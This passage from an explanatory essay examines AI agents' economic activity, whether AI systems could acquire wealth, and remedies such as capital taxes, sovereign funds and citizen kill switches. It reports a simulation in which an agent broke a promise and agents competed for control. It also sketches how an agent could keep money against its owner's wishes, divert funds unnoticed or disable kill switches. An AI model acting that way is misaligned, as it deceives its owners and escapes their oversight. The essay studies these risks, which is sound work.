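Tradebytes also quotes Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who expects more AI agents than people to be making transactions online "very soon". It quotes Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the rival exchange Binance, who expects agents to make a million times more payments than people do, all in cryptocurrency. Both men have a commercial interest in this happening, and their predictions can't be used to estimate how much agents spend today.

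The number of payments is a poor measure of wealth. An agent that bought $10 worth of computing in 10,000 instalments would make more payments than most people make in years. The total value of payments can also mislead. If someone made 1,000 transfers of $100 between their own two wallets, the recorded payments would total $100,000 even though nothing was sold. A measure of real commerce would have to exclude transfers between accounts with the same owner, tests, and trades made only to inflate the figures.

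*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that would count as real commerce. Two AI assistants are trying to book the same holiday accommodation on the same date for different users. One pays the other to give way, and the assistant that gave way later spends the money on something its own user wants more. Both assistants bargain and handle money, but their users get the benefit.

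### Whether agents trade without being told to

In all these cases, a person told the agent to make money or to buy something. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) studied agents that had been given no economic strategy. It placed six identical agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a small simulated world for up to 25 days.

Each agent starts with 38 units of energy. It loses 3 units a day and another 0.08 each time it calls the underlying model, and it drops out for good when it has none left. New energy comes only from solving cybersecurity puzzles. There are three puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and each is assigned to a particular agent. The agents can send messages, give each other energy, vote, and stand for election as leader.

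The instructions told the agents to survive. They didn't tell them to lend, cooperate, share fairly or keep their promises, but the agents began to do some of these things anyway. In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers, averaging about 1.6 units each. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't otherwise have paid the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still active after the charge. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers. Agents also made loans and offered work in exchange for votes. One agent promised a puzzle to a supporter, won the election, gave the puzzles to others, and later admitted breaking its promise.

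The agents earned 944 units in total, while daily charges and model calls cost them roughly 3,800. They ran mostly on the energy they started with, and the average agent lasted about 11 days.

Zhang and Shang then changed the rules to see what the behaviour depended on. In a single world without puzzles, the agents sent messages and held elections but made no transfers. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference in worlds where agents still dropped out. Letting the elected leader assign puzzles, instead of assigning them at random, increased inequality in access to work and in energy. The combined measure of the two, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.085.

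Another change made energy worthless, so that an agent without any could carry on as before. Transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds. But the agents still competed to decide who got the puzzles, and held 89 contested elections. They apparently sought control over a scarce resource even when their survival wasn't threatened.

This is weak evidence that AI systems will seek wealth for themselves. The models learned from human writing, which includes many accounts of loans, elections and broken promises, so they may have been imitating people in similar situations. The researchers also built a world where the puzzles were the only work and there was little else to compete for.

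The experiment also differs from real markets in that its agents had no owners, human customers or outside suppliers, and nobody could confiscate their earnings. Of these differences, the lack of owners matters most for whether an agent keeps what it earns. The result about leaders applies better to real agents. If a company lets one agent assign work or budgets to others, it should check which agents benefit, even if it never told any of them to compete.

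### How far an economy of agents is sealed off

No one outside Zhang and Shang's worlds could gain or lose by what happened in them. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. They call such an economy intentional if people design it for a purpose and emergent if it develops as people adopt agents. They also describe how permeable it is, meaning how much events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

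Zhang and Shang's worlds are intentional and almost completely impermeable. Andon Market is extremely permeable, since Luna buys real goods with real dollars. An agent economy that is both emergent and fully permeable is the ordinary economy with agents taking part, and Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading roughly toward that unless people act.

Permeability, or how freely an agent market trades with the human economy, determines what an agent's wealth can buy. Suppose an agent earns 10 million tokens in a market where a token buys a dollar's worth of computing. If nobody outside that market accepts tokens, the agent can outbid other agents for computing, but it can't outbid people for land or food. If it can freely exchange tokens for dollars, it can bid for anything people buy. The argument that markets will pass resources to AI systems therefore holds only if the economy is permeable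 and agents keep what they earn.

Losses spread in the same way. Suppose a bank lends $8 million against those 10 million tokens, and their value then falls 90%, to $1 million. The bank could lose $7 million. If the bank had never accepted tokens, the loss would stay with whoever had put money into the market. Tomašev and colleagues compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices. People would have just as little time to intervene in a market where agents made thousands of decisions in an instant.

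One proposal is to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money. This could slow the spread of a crisis but not remove the risk, because agents would still need to spend real money to do useful things for people, such as booking a hotel. The exchange controls would also be hard for any one company or country to maintain, since they work only if others maintain them too.

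A barrier around the agents wouldn't prevent inequality among their users either. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals. If an assistant gets its user a 2% better price on everything, a household that spends $50,000 a year saves $1,000, while a company that spends $50 million saves $1 million. The people who can afford the best assistants would often be those with the most to spend, so wealth could become more concentrated among people even if the AI systems kept none of it.

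### What AI systems control now

By legal title, AI systems own nothing, not even the shop that calls itself AI-owned.

AI agents control more money if control means making the everyday decisions about it. Andon Labs gave Luna and the 15 online businesses a total of $115,000, of which about $72,000 was left at the last count. Automated trading programs, most of them much simpler than today's AI agents, direct far more money on the stock market. But trading firms own those programs and can switch them off, just as Andon Labs can take back Luna's debit card.

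An agent has effective control only if its owner cannot overrule it, and none of these businesses clearly meets that test. Manfred's wallet might, if only the agent has the key, but there is no good evidence that this is the case or that the wallet holds much money.

AI systems also don't seem to benefit. The Stockholm café's spending on Mona keeps the agent running, but the money goes to the company that supplies the model, and through it to staff, suppliers and shareholders. The investors who lose money on these experiments are also human.

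To keep money against its owner's wishes, an agent would need a place to run that the owner couldn't shut down and someone willing to accept its payments for computing, as well as a secret key. Anthropic warns that more intelligent and autonomous systems may in future have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Today's agents have done poorly in business, which would limit how long they could survive on their own. If an agent escaped with the $60,000 left in Luna's account and spent $12 an hour on computing, it would run out of money in about seven months unless it earned some. It could last longer by running only occasionally, but would then have less time to find paying customers.

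## How AI ownership differs from concentration among people, and which remedies fit each

Suppose that most people end up sharing 5% of the world's wealth, and either a few thousand families or a large number of AI systems hold the other 95%. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, note that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the profits from its machines, because residents don't get the money either way. But families and AI systems would use the wealth differently, and people would have different ways of getting some of it back from each.

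### Whose wants the wealth serves

Even selfish human owners need clean air, food and a tolerable climate, and their neighbours benefit from these too. Many owners also care about their relatives, their country or a charity. An AI system needs electricity, chips and cooling, so its spending could make the planet worse for people without harming itself.

It is also hard to know what an AI system wants. Hadfield and Koh compare giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation, and conclude that we can't be sure what AI agents are optimising. An AI system with good values might spend money better than a cruel dynasty would, and Barnett's argument for a peaceful transfer is strongest in that case. But people have long experience of what rich humans want and almost none of what a rich AI system would want.

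The difference between human and AI owners matters less as fortunes grow. A person with $1 trillion and a 10% return receives $100 billion a year. If she spends $1 billion on herself and reinvests the rest, 99% of her income goes back into machines. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses one model both for owners who already have nearly everything they want and for AI systems that pursue their own goals, because hardly any of the output reaches human consumers in either case. However, a human owner could still decide at any time to spend her fortune on other people, for example by building hospitals.

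### Whether the holders need other people

Feudal lords depended on peasants, stewards, clerks and blacksmiths, and industrialists later needed healthy workers who could read. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that this dependence is partly why European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories.

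Carvalho, an Oxford economist, imagines a rich family whose car factory switches to making robots. The robots grow the family's food and do its housework, so the family no longer needs workers or customers. If robots also guard the estate, the family doesn't need soldiers either. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf similarly worries about states that no longer need their citizens. This worry applies even if every machine has a human owner.

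At first, AI systems would need people more than human owners do. Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco gift shop, needed humans to sign its lease and employ its staff. After full automation, human owners would probably need people more than AI systems would, because they would still want friends, rivals and an audience. But that would protect few people, because a thousand families could find all the company they wanted among a small part of humanity.

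### What breaks up fortunes

Human fortunes shrink when heirs overspend, divorce or fall out with each other. Trusts like those Trammell and Patel expect would prevent much of the overspending.

AI systems don't age, but developers replace their models often, and a new model may pursue different goals from the last. Copies of one model may have few conflicts with each other, but a shared flaw could ruin them all at once. The wealth of AI systems might therefore be quite unstable while developers control the next version, and much more durable once they no longer do.

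Trammell and Patel particularly want to tax large inheritances. Such a tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do, because people tend to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. A 40% inheritance tax paid once every 30 years takes about as much as an annual tax of 1.7%. But an AI system that never dies or a company without owners would never pay it. Rich families could avoid the tax by moving their money into such companies, which would turn concentration among people into AI acquisition. Britain already deals with a similar problem by charging many trusts up to 6% every ten years, or up to about 0.6% a year.

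### Whether people could take the wealth back

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their police and armies, and those people can refuse orders. Workers can strike, and taxpayers can demand a say in how the government spends their money. Machines that do the work, generate the tax revenue and provide security would weaken all of these pressures, whether a person or an AI system gives the orders.

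Governments can confiscate an AI system's wealth more easily than a person's, so AI acquisition should be easier to reverse early on than concentration among people. Reversing it would become much harder if the systems ran essential services or had copies in many countries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give governments more time to act while AI systems still needed people.

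Existing welfare states are the best evidence that people can keep an income without doing useful work. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, but also disabled and destitute people. Pensioners have the advantage of voting, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Support for people with severe disabilities is stronger evidence that governments also help people they don't need, since many recipients have never worked and could not threaten anyone.

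But in all of these countries, the people receiving support live among a large number of workers who pay taxes and staff the state. No country has supported nearly everyone from the profits of a few machine owners. Countries that live on oil money come closest, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of governments that can ignore their citizens. Outcomes in these countries vary a great deal. Kuwait provides generous benefits to its citizens, while most people in Equatorial Guinea have remained poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. The institutions a country has before the money arrives therefore seem to matter a lot.

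The samurai, whom Carvalho mentions, were Japan's hereditary warriors, and they lost the stipends they received from the state. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. The government converted their stipends into bonds in 1876, and its conscript army crushed a samurai rebellion the next year. Many samurai found other careers, which would be harder for people in a fully automated economy. The samurai also differed from pensioners in that they had no vote and few other Japanese could expect to join them.

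### When a few owners leave everything to AI

The two dangers occur together when a few people own machines that do everything but can no longer overrule them, as could happen at Ruth's trading firm.

Inequality among people could fall even as AI systems gain wealth. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which people keep a slow-growing part, while AI systems accumulate their own machines and take nearly all the growth. Income gaps among people might then narrow again after an initial rise.

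Suppose that people hold $100 trillion, of which the richest 1% hold $60 trillion. The richest 1% then give $50 trillion to foundations that AI systems control and no person can overrule. Human wealth is now $50 trillion, of which the richest 1% hold $10 trillion. Their share has fallen from 60% to 20%, although everyone else still holds the same $40 trillion. To detect such a change, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major company decisions AI systems make.

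Developers' choices could determine whether AI ownership or concentration among people is the greater danger. A reply to the forum post *On Owning Galaxies* argues that future AI systems may follow a specification written by the company that built them, as today's are meant to. If the specification requires a system to obey its owner, wealth stays under human control but may be very concentrated. If it requires the system to use its own judgement about what is good, more control passes to the AI. In both cases, the few people who write the specification have enormous influence.

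### What happens when managers know more than owners

An owner can find it hard to get a better-informed manager to serve the owner's interests, which economists call a principal-agent problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents, as well as the legal rules for people who act on behalf of others. Human cases suggest that owners can often keep control without understanding everything their managers do, but only under certain conditions.

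In 2021, a small investment firm called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the oil company's board against management's wishes because large fund managers voted for its candidates. Shareholders could overrule executives who knew far more about oil than they did, since they had other experts to choose from. The millions of savers whose money the funds had invested received the dividends but mostly took no part in deciding how to vote.

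The right to dismiss a manager is much less useful if nobody can replace them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. A company that has lost every employee able to run it without its AI would have similar trouble dismissing the AI, even if the AI did nothing to resist.

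Pension savers have also lost money without knowing it. The publisher Robert Maxwell took more than £400 million from his companies' pension funds, and the theft was discovered only after he died in 1991. The funds were trusts, in which trustees hold assets for other people's benefit. Courts can remove dishonest trustees, but only after someone notices the dishonesty.

An owner who looked only at investment returns would struggle to notice an AI manager secretly diverting money. If the manager took half a percentage point a year from a fund whose annual returns typically vary by 15 points, the owner would need about 3,600 years of returns to be reasonably sure that the shortfall wasn't bad luck. Even if comparison with similar funds reduced the variation to two points, it would take 64 years. An auditor who checked the payments might find the missing money in a week, provided the auditor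 wasn't relying on the same AI.

Legal title gives owners real control if they can find out what a manager is doing, replace the manager, and get a court to enforce the change. AI could make it harder to monitor or replace managers long before anyone changes the law. Cases involving human managers are also more reassuring than they should be, because those managers could go to prison and were not vastly more capable than everyone checking their work.

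### Trammell and Ho's scale

Trammell and Ho, both of Epoch AI, arrange the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give people over capital. They set aside how much money the state raises so they can compare schemes that distribute the same amount.

Philanthropy gives people the least control. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who cooperate only with owners who make an annual payment to everyone else. This arrangement could last if every owner expected the others to punish anyone who stopped paying, but a single shock or renegotiation could end it. As far as Trammell and Ho know, nobody proposes relying on it.

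Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. People can influence companies only by voting for politicians, who tax and regulate those companies. Growiec and colleagues add that the payment has to rise with income from capital, or it will become insignificant as the economy grows. Owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state which distributes most people's income will gain power over them while it stops depending on their taxes.

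A sovereign wealth fund gives the state slightly more control than a tax does, because the state owns shares and can vote them. The fund also keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, whereas the state might lose the revenue from a tax. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

Universal basic capital gives the shares directly to citizens, so they can vote and collect dividends without going through the government. Growiec and colleagues think people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings. If 3% of the remaining holders sold their shares each year, only 40% of the original holders would still have any after 30 years, and most of the buyers would already be rich. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling to cover an emergency or make a better investment.

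The strongest version on the scale adds physical control. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and a device that could redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. People who no longer had labour to withhold in a strike could then withhold their machines instead. Trammell and Ho admit that these "kill switches" may sound cartoonish and could be extremely dangerous if done badly, but use them to show what complete control would mean.

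One person's switch would have little effect on the economy. If a tenth of citizens used theirs together, a tenth of the equipment would stop, which would be a serious threat. But hackers might operate the switches, an AI system might disable them or route work around them, and hospitals would need electricity during the dispute. Switches are most plausible for equipment that people can stop safely and disconnect by hand.

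The government could also give people cash and let them buy as much control as they want. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why this might not be enough: people might save too little, widespread ownership might protect everyone from a powerful few, and the state might manage investments or install switches more cheaply than individuals could. The second reason applies to both dangers, since an economy with many human owners is harder for one family or one AI system to dominate, but only if the owners can direct what they own.

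### Millions of owners, one AI manager

Spreading shares widely could make it easier for AI systems to gain control. Suppose an independent audit of an AI-run company costs $1 million and would save its shareholders $10 million. A billionaire who owns 20% gains $2 million from the audit, so she pays for it. If 340 million citizens own the company equally, each gains about three cents, and nobody has a reason to pay.

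A sovereign wealth fund that votes for everyone could solve this, which is one of Trammell and Ho's arguments for such funds. It could pay for audits and insist on human directors across thousands of companies. But if the fund relied on one AI model to choose investments and cast votes, that model might control more wealth than any billionaire, while official figures showed almost perfect equality.

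Citizens could also use their own AI agents to watch over companies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) explains that this would not automatically put citizens on equal terms, because people can differ in whether they have agents, how good their agents are, and how many they can run. A citizen with one cheap agent could easily lose an argument with a company that runs ten thousand excellent ones.

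### Taxes on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy for concentration is a progressive tax on capital, which takes a larger percentage from larger fortunes. They think full automation would make this tax politically easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. But the tax would discourage saving, and lower saving would slow growth more after full automation than it does today.

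Higher returns could also let capital leave a high-tax country much faster. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a 5% return, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At a 100% return, it takes no more than a year. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates for the most profitable companies, building on the international minimum tax rules developed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Even a global profit tax could miss Carvalho's self-sufficient family, whose robots never sell anything, but a tax on the robots themselves would reach it.

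Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption while people still own the machines and spend the proceeds, because this doesn't discourage investment. But a consumption tax would raise very little from the trillionaire described earlier, since even a 50% tax on her $1 billion of spending would take only 0.5% of her income that year. If AI systems absorbed most of the economy's output for their own purposes, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly.

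In one model, an AI system owns all the capital, spends a fixed share on its own goals, and reinvests the rest after tax. People live on the tax revenue, as if harvesting from a growing tree. In the simplest version, the best tax rate depends only on how impatient people are. If they value something a year away at 96% of its value today, the rate is 4%.

Suppose capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax. A higher tax rate would give people more at first but slow that growth.

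| Tax rate | Revenue in the first year, as a share of capital | Growth of capital and revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8% | 15.2% a year |
| 20% | 24% | −4% a year |

After nine years, the 4% tax brings in more than the 20% tax. Korinek and Lockwood get a best rate of about 11% under different assumptions about how willing people are to wait. People could become very rich under any of these lower rates, but the AI system would still decide how to invest the wealth that isn't taxed. The model also assumes that the system can't refuse to pay.

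Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on the tokens that AI models process to become irrelevant in the long run, because as AI software becomes abundant, income will move to the scarce chips and robots it runs on. They also discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues to auction a limited number of permits to build computing hardware and robots, and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade because they would have to pay before they built anything.

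Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, which would stop the thriftiest families' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Such a rule could backfire if applied to companies run by AI systems, because a system could meet it by buying more computing power for itself. To help people, the rule would have to count only payments to them.

### Bans and required human control

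State laws against AI personhood imply a ban on AI systems owning assets. Such a ban would leave ownership with people or their companies. It would not reduce concentration among people, and might increase it, because profits that an AI system could have kept would go to existing owners. It would also rule out Salib and Goldstein's plan to promote peace between humans and AI systems through trade.

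*How to Count AIs* considers milder limits on companies run by AI. Governments could keep these companies out of critical sectors, or let them grow only as they build a record of trustworthy behaviour. A record is less useful if a system can behave well until it becomes powerful, so developers might also have to train systems in different ways so that they don't all share the same goals. These measures could limit how much any one AI system controls while still letting people benefit from its work.

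Requiring humans to control companies deals more directly with the loss of control, but it would fail if they had to approve every decision. If an AI system made 10,000 decisions an hour, five directors who divided them equally would have 1.8 seconds for each. The directors could realistically keep the power to stop large payments, replace the AI and shut down a line of business. They would need to practise using that power, and have staff who could run the company in the meantime.

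Kulveit and colleagues regard bans and required oversight as stopgaps. The more profit companies lose by following a rule, the more they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts strict rules when its rivals don't may fall behind them. Human control also doesn't make wealth less concentrated. If five directors and a few shareholders firmly control machines that do all the work, they prevent AI systems from acquiring wealth but hold the power themselves.

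### Which remedy helps with which danger

| Remedy | Concentration among people | AI acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Helps only while owners choose to give | Worsens it if donors put AI in charge of the money |
| Universal basic income | Narrows income gaps but leaves ownership as it is | Gives people a share of the income, but no direct control |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Helps, though the officials who run it gain power | Helps if people direct the fund, worsens it if AI does |
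| Universal basic capital | Helps a lot if people can't sell their shares | Keeps title with people, but may weaken supervision |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Helps a lot, and gives citizens a way to strike | Helps if AI can't disable the switches |
| Progressive tax on capital | Helps a lot if countries cooperate | Helps if it also covers AI-run companies and trusts |
| Ban on AI ownership | Doesn't help, and may send more profit to existing owners | Prevents legal title but not control |
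| Required human control | Doesn't help on its own | Helps if the people in charge can overrule the AI |

A progressive capital tax and a sovereign wealth fund could each help with both dangers, but would work better together. Revenue from the tax could buy shares for the fund, which could then use its votes to demand audits and human control. However, this combination gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the state. Universal basic capital avoids some of that risk by giving votes to citizens, but they would still need a well-paid human organisation to investigate companies for them.

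The order of these steps could matter as much as the choice between them. Citizens who receive shares while they still have jobs, votes and useful skills can insist on shareholder voting rights and independent auditors. If they wait until machines do all the work, they may have to accept whatever terms the owners or their AI systems offer.
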